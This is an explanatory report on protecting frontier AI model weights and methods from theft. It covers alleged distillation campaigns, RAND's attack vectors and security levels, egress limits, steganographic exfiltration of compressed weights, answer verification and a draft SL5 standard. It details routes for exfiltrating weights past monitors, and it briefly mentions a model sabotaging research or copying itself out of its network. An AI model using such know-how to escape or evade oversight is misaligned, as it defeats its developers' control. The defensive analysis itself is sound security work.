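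On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claim that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests across different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

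Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that Beijing was likely aware of the work, but the agencies did not accuse the government of directing it. Headlines about theft by "China" obscure this distinction.

A few billion tokens is a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 2.5 trillion tokens, so a campaign that collected 10 billion would have

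10 billion ÷ 2,500 billion = 0.4%

as much. A company could not build a leading model from so little data alone. For post-training, however, where a thousand well-chosen examples can make a marked difference, it is an enormous amount. It is also cheap. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, producing 10 billion tokens costs about $50,000. Customers pay more than the bare running cost, and newer models cost more to run, but the total would still be tiny beside the cost of training a leading model.

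Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), describes accounts that tried to make Claude reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. Other accounts had models judge one another's answers. Anthropic banned accounts, blocked internet addresses and began summarising Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full. These measures cannot stop a company from buying logs of ordinary customers' past conversations, and resellers can provide access in countries where the developer offers none.

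China rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI companies, but its denial does not address how particular accounts behaved. Much of the evidence comes from American developers that compete with the accused companies, and outsiders cannot examine the account records. Large-scale copying likely took place, given how consistent the accusations are and how cheap and easy distillation is, but it is far less certain how much the copying contributed to China's best models.

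DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. They attribute its success partly to better methods, including distillation, so copying American models' answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chinese models have also helped an American company. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

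### How much does the absence of a known theft prove?

The answer depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the chance, judged beforehand, that someone has stolen a leading model, and d the chance that the public would know about such a theft by now. If no report has appeared,

chance of a theft = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theft has occurred, before considering whether one has been reported. If nine in ten thefts would become public, the absence of a report lowers that chance to about 2%. If only one in ten would, it lowers the chance to about 18%. These inputs are invented, but they show why the absence of a report is strong evidence that some thieves haven't succeeded and almost no evidence about others.

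The public record is good evidence that nobody has stolen and released a leading closed model, but it is poor evidence that no state has secretly stolen one. A person who posts weights online, as happened with LLaMA, reveals the theft at once. A gang that demands a ransom reveals it at least to the victim, and may publish the files if the victim refuses to pay. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says that most long-term intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

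Victims also have reasons to stay silent. Admitting a theft could frighten customers and investors, invite regulation and reveal to the thief what the company knows. A developer may keep even a limited breach private, as OpenAI did with its 2023 intrusion. But many more people would probably know about a theft of weights, including investigators, cloud providers and government officials, and any of them could tell a journalist. The OpenAI breach stayed secret for about 15 months after the company told its staff.

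The thief's later models might also reveal a theft. When the Mistral model appeared anonymously, users soon suspected its origin because it behaved so much like Mistral's own, and Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark. If a company published weights derived from a stolen model, the original developer could compare them with its own and look for similarities. Similar answers would be much weaker evidence, because a model distilled from the original's outputs would also answer like it.

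Rapid progress by a competitor is weaker evidence of theft than politicians sometimes suggest. The Cipher Brief reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus and level with OpenAI's latest models. In AISI's hacking tests, however, it was four to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the type of task. A company running stolen copies of those models should have had no such gap. The alleged distillation campaigns also suggest that the weights were not stolen, since a company that already had Claude's weights could generate all the answers it wanted on its own machines, without networks of false accounts.

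That reasoning applies only to companies that publish or sell what they build. A security service that had copied a model for espionage might not share it with Chinese start-ups or anyone else, and might never use it in a public product. Evidence of such a theft would more likely come from a defector, another country's spies or a developer that found traces of the intrusion in its own records.

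## By what routes could weights be taken, and can their size slow a thief?

No theft of a leading developer's weights has been publicly confirmed, so there are no known cases to show how such thefts usually happen. RAND instead listed the methods a thief could use. It kept a method if it found evidence that real attackers had used it, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely. That left 38 methods, which RAND calls attack vectors, in nine categories.

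RAND then estimated how likely each class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states' top-priority operations (OC5), was to succeed by each route.

| Category and number of vectors | Example | Least capable class with more than a 20% chance | Chance for OC3 (gangs and insiders) | Chance for OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacking software that its owner hasn't patched | OC1 | 60–80% | over 80% |
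| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | OC1 | over 80% | over 80% |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Exploiting a flaw in the program that checks permissions | OC3 | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less protected copy of the file | OC1 | 40–60% | over 80% |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Exploiting flaws in machine learning software | OC2 | 60–80% | over 80% |
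| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Tapping a communications line | OC3 | 20–40% | over 80% |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Getting past locks and entry controls | OC4 | up to 20% | over 80% |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising a service or equipment that the company uses | OC2 | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | OC3 | 60–80% | over 80% |

Real attacks often combine categories. In the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, the attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch had existed for more than two years. The attacker then recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material. The thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network. Some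 of the tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Nine of the 38 vectors are out of reach for anyone below OC4, according to RAND's table of scores, though its text gives the number as eight. They include armed break-ins, placing a spy among job candidates, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as a machine's electrical emissions. A company can put these aside if it only wants to stop criminals, but not if it wants to stop states, because an OC5 operation has a better than 60% chance of succeeding with 29 of the 38 vectors.

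### How far to trust the estimates

Each score is the chance that a single operation using one vector succeeds against an average technology company with only basic protection. If the vector attacks a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has it. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, though several obstacles may remain. The 60–80% score for bribery therefore doesn't mean that most gangs could buy a leading model's weights from an employee.

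The chance also rises with the number of attempts. If each of ten independent operations had a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

RAND asked the experts it interviewed for scores, showed them draft results, invited corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. It then chose scores near the middle of the opinions it had heard, ignoring claims that known attacks contradicted. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may rest on the judgement of a few people.

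The experts largely agreed about ordinary network attacks. They disagreed much more about physical entry, supply chains and human spies, and especially about side channels and how many zero-days a state can draw on at once. On the AI-specific vectors, most agreed that the uncertainty was large. RAND warns that the scores may understate the threat from states, whose best methods are secret. The scores also date from 2024, before AI models could find zero-days for a few thousand dollars. The scores for amateurs and lone professionals are probably the most out of date.

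### The stages of a theft

An outside thief has to reach the company's network, gain access to the weights, copy them and get the copy out. Most of the 38 vectors help with the first two steps.

Quick patching, phishing-resistant login keys, and checks on suppliers make it harder for attackers to reach the network. RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a caller can still trick an employee into revealing a password even if the company's software has no flaws.

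To keep an intruder who is already inside from reaching the weights, the company can limit how many people may read them, require a second person to approve each access, and encrypt the stored file. Some of RAND's experts worried about emergency accounts, which let an administrator or a legal department override the usual controls. Such an account may give access to everything at once, and its holder may know little about security.

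Weights are harder to copy if the company keeps them in a few closely watched places and records every program that reads them. Staff can use the model through software that returns answers but cannot export the weights. Encrypted processing would also help here by keeping the weights unreadable to outsiders while the model runs.

Limits on outgoing data, inspection of outgoing traffic and searches for portable drives make it harder to remove a stolen copy of the weights. An attacker with many zero-days may be able to disable monitoring software, so RAND considers such software much less reliable against states than against criminals.

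Insiders can skip the early stages. So could the people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model, because they already had copies. For everyone else, weights differ most from other secrets at the last stage, because moving several terabytes out of a network takes much longer than the fraction of a second needed for a stolen password.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a protected network:

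transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate.

For the two-terabyte model described earlier, that gives

16,000 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days.

A thief could finish the first transfer overnight, but the second would take more than three weeks, during which security staff could notice it and cut the connection.

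A company that sells text can accept a low limit on outgoing data because text takes up little space. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A data centre serving a million such users would send out 30 gigabytes a day, an average of 0.35 megabytes per second. A limit of one megabyte per second would leave room for busy hours.

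A large service with a hundred million users would send them 3 terabytes a day, more than the whole weight file. If a thief could use all of that capacity, the theft would take 16 hours. A large developer therefore has to set limits for each site or group of machines, track the total, and make sure that the data leaving really is answers to customers. Agents that write software all day also produce far more than ten pages. Images, voice and video need even more capacity. By Brown and colleagues' estimates, a user who also receives half an hour of voice and half an hour of video a day takes almost 40,000 times as much data as one who receives only text. Brown and colleagues also suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce media, so that the text model can keep a low limit.

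Training makes low limits harder to keep. A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let engineers resume after a failure. A checkpoint usually also holds data that the training software needs, so it can be several times the size of the weights. Moving even a two-terabyte checkpoint to another data centre within an hour takes about 4.4 gigabits per second. If a company trains one model at several sites, a limit low enough to stop a thief would also stop the training, because the sites have to exchange updates throughout the run and each exchange can be as large as the model.

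The company can send this traffic over a separate encrypted link that connects only its own sites, and keep the low limit on all traffic to the internet. Every site on the link then needs the same protection, because a thief can move the file to the weakest site and take it out from there.

RAND's experts had what it calls a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The first view fits a cluster that only answers text questions, which loses little from a low limit. The second fits systems where researchers move models around every day and would constantly need exceptions. Anthropic has adopted such limits. To defend against states, RAND recommends enforcing them in hardware, because an intruder who controls a machine can change a limit set in its software.

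### Shrinking the file

The time calculation assumes the thief has to send the whole file. Developers already shrink models to make them cheaper to run by storing each weight less precisely, often in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Brown and colleagues asked how much further a thief could shrink them. A company needs the smaller model to work immediately and run fast, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

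The study assumes that an intruder already controls a server that runs the model and can read its unencrypted weights. The intruder can't plug in a drive, and the developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the stolen data has to leave hidden inside normal-looking answers to accounts that the thief controls. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. The study's model of success is

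days needed = compressed file size ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of that data that can be stolen weights)

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days.

Brown and colleagues base their estimates on a model like GPT-4, whose 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 terabytes. They assume that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts, that a tenth of the output can carry hidden data, and that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. These assumptions give the following times.

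| What the accounts receive | Full-size file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | under 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With text alone, compression raises the chance of success from 0.25% to 83%. The paper's headline claim, that compression shortens a theft from months to days, matches the case with images.

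These results depend heavily on the inputs. Running 200,000 accounts without attracting attention would be very hard, and with 2,000 accounts even the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years. The assumed detection rate also strongly favours the thief, since a theft would go unnoticed for almost three years on average. If the detection rate were 1% a day, the chance of completing the 188-day theft would fall from 83% to 15%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out an important effect, namely that a thief who sends more data per day is probably easier to notice.

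### What compression does to the model

The researchers compressed two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, retrained them, and measured how much of their ability remained. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
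| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. Repairing the model took one billion tokens of training, compared with seven trillion originally. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the abilities must have survived in the compressed file.

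The exam score understates the damage, because the compressed model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. It typically gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original model did. Compression might reduce performance more on long tasks such as hacking, where small errors accumulate, than on a multiple-choice exam, but the study did not test any long tasks.

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at a smaller reduction in size. It also received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the comparison can't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that they are easier. They found that Llama-3-70B's weights changed very little when compressed 160-fold, but they did not test the compressed model's ability. The paper's claim that a thief could reach 100-fold compression therefore has much weaker support than its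 results at 8-fold and 14-fold. Its theft estimates also use 32-fold compression, which is slightly more than the highest level at which they tested ability. At that highest tested level, the smaller model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

A security plan should still assume that a thief needs to send only a tenth of the file, which would cut the 23-day transfer at one megabyte per second to a little over two days. But many developers already serve their models at reduced precision, so the file's size may already include some of that tenfold saving.

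### Three changes to the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of altering the weights to protect them. First, they trained a model to make its weights less similar to one another and therefore harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10% harder, too little to delay a thief much.

Another defence regularly scrambles the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could partly undo the scrambling with standard mathematics, and they got a single recovered layer working after very little training. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence may have some value, but it isn't reliable on its own.

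The third, which they recommend, is a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to record when a copy was made and which server held it. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it remained readable after the researchers trained the model on 1.2 million more tokens. If investigators can examine the thief's copy, the watermark can help them prove that the model is stolen and find the server it came from, but it cannot stop the theft.

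The researchers did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. Their method of theft also involves far more retraining than the watermark test did. For the smaller Qwen2 model, it uses one billion tokens, over 800 times as many as the test. It is unknown whether the watermark would survive the attack the paper describes.

### Checking the model's answers

An egress limit controls how much data leaves, but a thief can still hide weights in the traffic it allows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model produced the answers its server sent.

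A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the same model, question and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. A compromised server that hides data in an answer has to choose some tokens to encode that data, and those choices will look wrong when somebody repeats the calculation.

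In the proposed system, the developer records every question, answer and seed, and a separate, well-protected server rechecks a random sample. Checking takes less computation than answering because the server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The sample can be small. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, checking 460 messages at random would give a 99% chance of including at least one that did, although confirming a theft would probably require checking more.

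The repeated answer doesn't always match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations. In the experiments, rounding could change which token was chosen at about 2% of positions. The checking server accepts any token that could plausibly result from rounding and flags the rest. To avoid being flagged, a thief can hide data only in choices between acceptable tokens, and Rinberg and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much data those choices can carry.

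They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry hidden data without the system flagging it:

slowdown = 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200.

They estimate that with the check, stealing a one-terabyte model through a connection that carries about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The one-day figure assumes that all outgoing traffic carries stolen data, so a real thief would take longer with or without the check.

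The estimate also assumes the weights can't be compressed. A thief who shrank the file 14-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with their smallest model, would need about two weeks rather than 200 days. Answer checking would still make the theft take 200 times as long, but developers can't count on having 200 days to respond.

The paper reports two different false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. On a million honest tokens, the first would produce up to 10,000 flags and the second about 100. Either rate could work if security staff look for patterns across many answers, but investigating each flag would be impractical at the higher rate.

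The guarantee also assumes that the checking server is honest, the records are complete, and the choice of answers to check is unpredictable. The thief must not be able to manipulate the seeds, which could otherwise carry hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues exclude side channels and physical theft, and they did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Some versions of it might leave more room for hidden data.

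Once the system raises an alarm, the developer still has to act. It can slow down the accounts involved or disconnect the server for investigation. It could also hold back each answer until it passes the check, which would prevent some leaks but make customers wait.

### What egress limits cannot stop

A thief who copies the weights onto a drive and carries it out of the building bypasses the network, so the time needed depends on how fast the drive can write. Only physical measures help against this, such as disabling the ports on machines that hold weights, banning personal devices and searching people at the exit.

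An insider with the right permissions can raise the limit or add an exception for one transfer. Network engineers sometimes have good reason to do this, especially when a training team needs to move a checkpoint, so an unusual setting may not look suspicious. If a second person must approve each change, an insider needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse. It also helps if the staff who manage the limit have no access to the weights.

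Copies held elsewhere need their own protection. A cloud provider may run the model in its data centres, and a business customer may have a copy on its premises. Backups and old checkpoints may sit on ordinary storage with a fast internet connection. A thief who compromises a supplier may reach one of these copies without entering the developer's best-protected network.

Egress limits do not prevent distillation either, and they do little to protect algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can learn some of these insights from a glimpse of a screen. Reconstructing the weights from a model's answers is much harder than distillation. The best result that Brown and colleagues cite for a language model recovered only its final layer.

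In most of its analysis of states, RAND assumes that a foreign government wants to take the weights secretly. A company is much more vulnerable if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it, because officers who can walk into the data centre don't have to send the weights out over its network.

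## What does protection against each class of attacker require?

A company needs a combination of measures to protect its weights, because closing one route to them leaves the others open. RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker class of the same number. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

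The researchers put each measure at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of using the route it blocks. They then adjusted the lists with experts, partly so that a single failure would not expose the weights. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also does everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Restricted and logged access to the weights; encryption; a second login factor; software updates within two weeks; a yearly internal review |
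| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers; a search for stray copies; physical security keys for login; an outside penetration test; a response team on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A few central storage places; interfaces that hinder copying; two-party authorisation; an insider programme; suppliers as secure as the company; critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems; two independent layers of security |
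| SL4 | Most state operations | Isolated storage; output limits enforced in hardware; confidential computing; a ban on personal devices near the machines; integrity tests for staff; attempts to steal the company's own weights; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; defences against side channels; hardware and software only from the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

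### What the main measures do

Every copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. At SL2 a company keeps the weights off laptops and looks for untracked copies on its network. At SL3 researchers can no longer make copies for themselves. Anyone who needs a full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive.

RAND also suggests limits on how many people have each kind of access at SL3. No more than 20 may copy the weights. If the company is 98% sure of each of them, as in the earlier example of 50 employees, the chance that at least one is dishonest is

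1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

Two-party authorisation means that one dishonest person isn't enough. The chance that at least two of the 20 are dishonest is

1 − 0.98^20 − (20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19) ≈ 6%,

and those two would still have to find each other. The rule fails if an honest colleague approves requests without reading them, or if the software has an emergency command that skips the second approval. The experts disagreed sharply about numbers. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

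Hardened interfaces let people use the weights without being able to copy them. Customers already work this way, sending text and receiving text. Researchers who train a model further could send in data and correction signals and get results back while the weights stay on the server. The security team has to check each function carefully, because even a function that returns a single weight would let a program copy a trillion weights by calling it a trillion times.

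Researchers also need to run code that nobody has checked. They could do so on a server that accepts any input but sends out very little. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. To carry out a two-terabyte file, one dishonest researcher would need

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per month = 2,000 months ≈ 167 years.

An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 40 months, or four if they could shrink the file tenfold, which companies should assume they can. Another suggestion in the same study is a much stricter cap, limiting total output to 1% of the weights' size per year, which would leave each of the 50 researchers about 33 megabytes a month.

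For the most demanding work, researchers could use an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronics, but this is expensive and hard to scale. Many current tools, including popular ones for studying a model's inner workings, fit none of these arrangements because they give the user the full weights. A company that wants to reach SL3 would have to replace or rebuild these tools.

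An insider programme starts with background checks on all employees. Those with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The company also teaches staff to recognise an approach by a spy. Spies can pose as anyone and fit their story to the target's beliefs, for instance by appealing to an employee's worry that AI is advancing too fast. Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs. A US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data found that people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. The figure covers only convicted employees, so it doesn't show how many innocent employees would have aroused the same suspicion.

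Supply-chain checks begin with a review of each vendor. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company itself, and no outside service may have access to the weights. Yet RAND also lets companies store weights with a cloud provider on dedicated machines, so it is unclear how the rule applies to the provider's staff.

At SL4 a company separates the stored weights from the rest of its network. It also adopts confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, even from the machine's operator. At SL5 it cuts the outside connection completely, except for models that serve customers. Protecting those models at SL5 is still a research problem.

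The company can test these protections by paying people to attack them. At SL2, an accredited outside firm does the testing. At SL3, the company hires an elite team, shows it the system's design and code, and has it act as an insider. At SL4, the testers try to steal the weights, and they need experience with the methods of intelligence agencies.

Independent layers are needed because a state may be ready to exploit a flaw in any one defence that the defenders don't know about. If an attacker had an even chance of getting past each layer, regardless of the others, the chance of getting past them all would be 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch them all off, in which case eight layers may protect little better than one.

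### What existing standards already cover

Many companies that handle other firms' data already follow a general security standard. SOC 2, common in the United States, is an auditor's report on whether a service company's controls meet criteria set by the accountants' professional body. ISO 27001 is an international standard under which a company assesses its risks, chooses controls and has an outside body certify how it manages them. NIST SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls for federal systems.

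A company that seriously follows SOC 2 or ISO 27001 has probably done much of what SL1 and SL2 ask for, such as access logs, encryption, updates, staff training and plans for handling a breach. But the company largely decides which risks matter and how strongly to guard against them, so an outsider can't tell from the certificate whether it prepared for petty criminals or a foreign intelligence service. RAND considers this freedom reasonable when the company would bear most of the loss, but a problem when a theft could harm everyone else.

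The upper levels include stricter government rules. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, which applies to contractors holding sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the most demanding US baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in restricted compartments, each of which requires its own clearance.

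The rules for classified systems suit this threat better than corporate standards do, because governments wrote them to keep out foreign spies. They already cover screened staff, guarded and shielded rooms, and separate networks. But they are harder to apply to a commercial model than to most classified information, which a small group can use by reading it in a closed room. The model's weights have to be in the memory of thousands of chips all day to serve the public over the internet, while researchers keep changing the model.

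Weights also have security advantages over most secrets, because hardly anyone needs to read them and the file is so large that a limit on outgoing data can delay its theft. General standards include such controls but leave the company to work out how much outgoing data is safe.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they hold weights, methods and training data in one place. It also lists sabotage of a training run among the main dangers, and a company could suffer such an attack even if its weights stayed secret.

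### The SL5 Standard

RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though neither necessarily endorses the whole document.

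The draft assumes an attacker in the top class, OC5. It would mainly be useful to a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. If so, the company could realistically keep that model off the internet, which a company that depends on subscriptions could not.

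RAND's levels deal with theft of the weights. The draft standard also covers tampering and disruption, and it protects research, software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out as well as the weights. It treats a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the network as an insider threat, though this version has no measures specifically against such behavior.

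The draft has 43 controls, which are single requirements such as approval by two people, grouped into 10 families of related controls. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint the general wording from NIST and usually add what a company must do at SL5. Eleven of the controls concern networks and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. Six of those nine mostly refer to existing NIST guidance, so the draft adds much more new material on networks than on suppliers.

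These 43 controls are only the ones that take longest to put in place. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that work with secret information.

The draft starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because a company can't add them quickly. It requires protected areas, called Red Zones, to have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless safety rules require them. Machines that process the protected models must sit in shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Chip makers must include security features in a design before manufacturing begins. Screening people for the most sensitive jobs also takes time, and the company first needs staff who know how to do it.

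Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so a company that reached SL5 in 2029 could still be a year too late. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but is not asking them to switch now. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with a similar purpose, covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

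### Three controls in a working data centre

One control creates Weight Enclaves, which are sealed parts of a network that has no internet connection. Every machine that reads the weights directly, whether to train, run or study the model, has to be inside an enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

The draft gives no figure for the cap. Suppose a company wants a theft to take at least a year, even if the thief shrinks a two-terabyte file tenfold:

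200,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 6,300 bytes per second.

At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1,600 tokens a second, enough for about 30 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A company that had automated its research would want to run thousands of agents. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or having the best model write only an outline of each experiment for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

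Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no direct network link may connect two enclaves. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. A company that trains one model at several sites would have to stop or find a method that needs far less communication between them. Thiergart and colleagues mention sites that synchronise once a day by exchanging drives, but call this speculative. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

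A separate control allows only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed to run inside an enclave. Researchers often type a command, look at the result and decide what to type next, but the draft prohibits working with the weights this way. A researcher who wanted to examine an odd value would have to write a program, get it tested and signed, and wait. In return, an intruder with a stolen login could not simply run a program that copies the weights. An attacker might still combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. The draft offers two possible remedies, but both need more work.

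The rules on entry would be the most visible change. Only people at the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a technician from the chip maker, needs a fully cleared escort throughout the visit. To keep two people on duty around the clock, a site would need

2 × 168 hours per week ÷ 40 hours per person = 8.4,

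so at least nine fully cleared employees, before allowing for holidays, illness or two repairs at once. This pulls against the aim of trusting as few people as possible. The draft limits the danger by having them watch one another.

The company, not the government, grants the clearances. Candidates fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company also interviews those at the top two levels and their references. It rescreens people at the highest level every 13 months. But it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private screening is enough against a state.

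### Why methods are harder to guard than files

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scheme to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Because a thief can learn some of these insights from a model's weights, a company first has to protect the weights to a suitable level and then add the measures for insights.

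A company's methods are harder to protect than its weights, because the weights are one large file that it can lock away, while the methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Even under the cap of 6,300 bytes per second, a one-page description of a method would leave the enclave in half a second. An employee could also reveal it by accident in conversation.

The experts thought that amateurs and lone professionals had little chance of stealing weights through bribery, extortion or other human spying. But they rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes to insights for every class, including amateurs, who can listen to conference talks or befriend researchers.

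The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their work requires and each project keeps its documents and systems separate. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At ISL3, a company labels information by sensitivity, runs an insider-threat programme and divides its network. ISL4 and ISL5 involve isolated, shielded offices, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

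Such restrictions hinder research more than restrictions on weights do, because a researcher can do good work without copying a weight file but hardly without discussing ideas with colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. That choice makes sense against a thief who just wants a working model, but it would leave a state with plenty of chips and engineers free to take the insights, which may be worth more to it than the weights.

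### How much the levels can promise

The levels rest on expert judgement. Nobody has tested them by attacking companies at each level and counting how many lost their weights. The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Experts agreed more on which measures belonged in each level than on which ones mattered most, so a company that can't afford them all has less guidance on which to choose.

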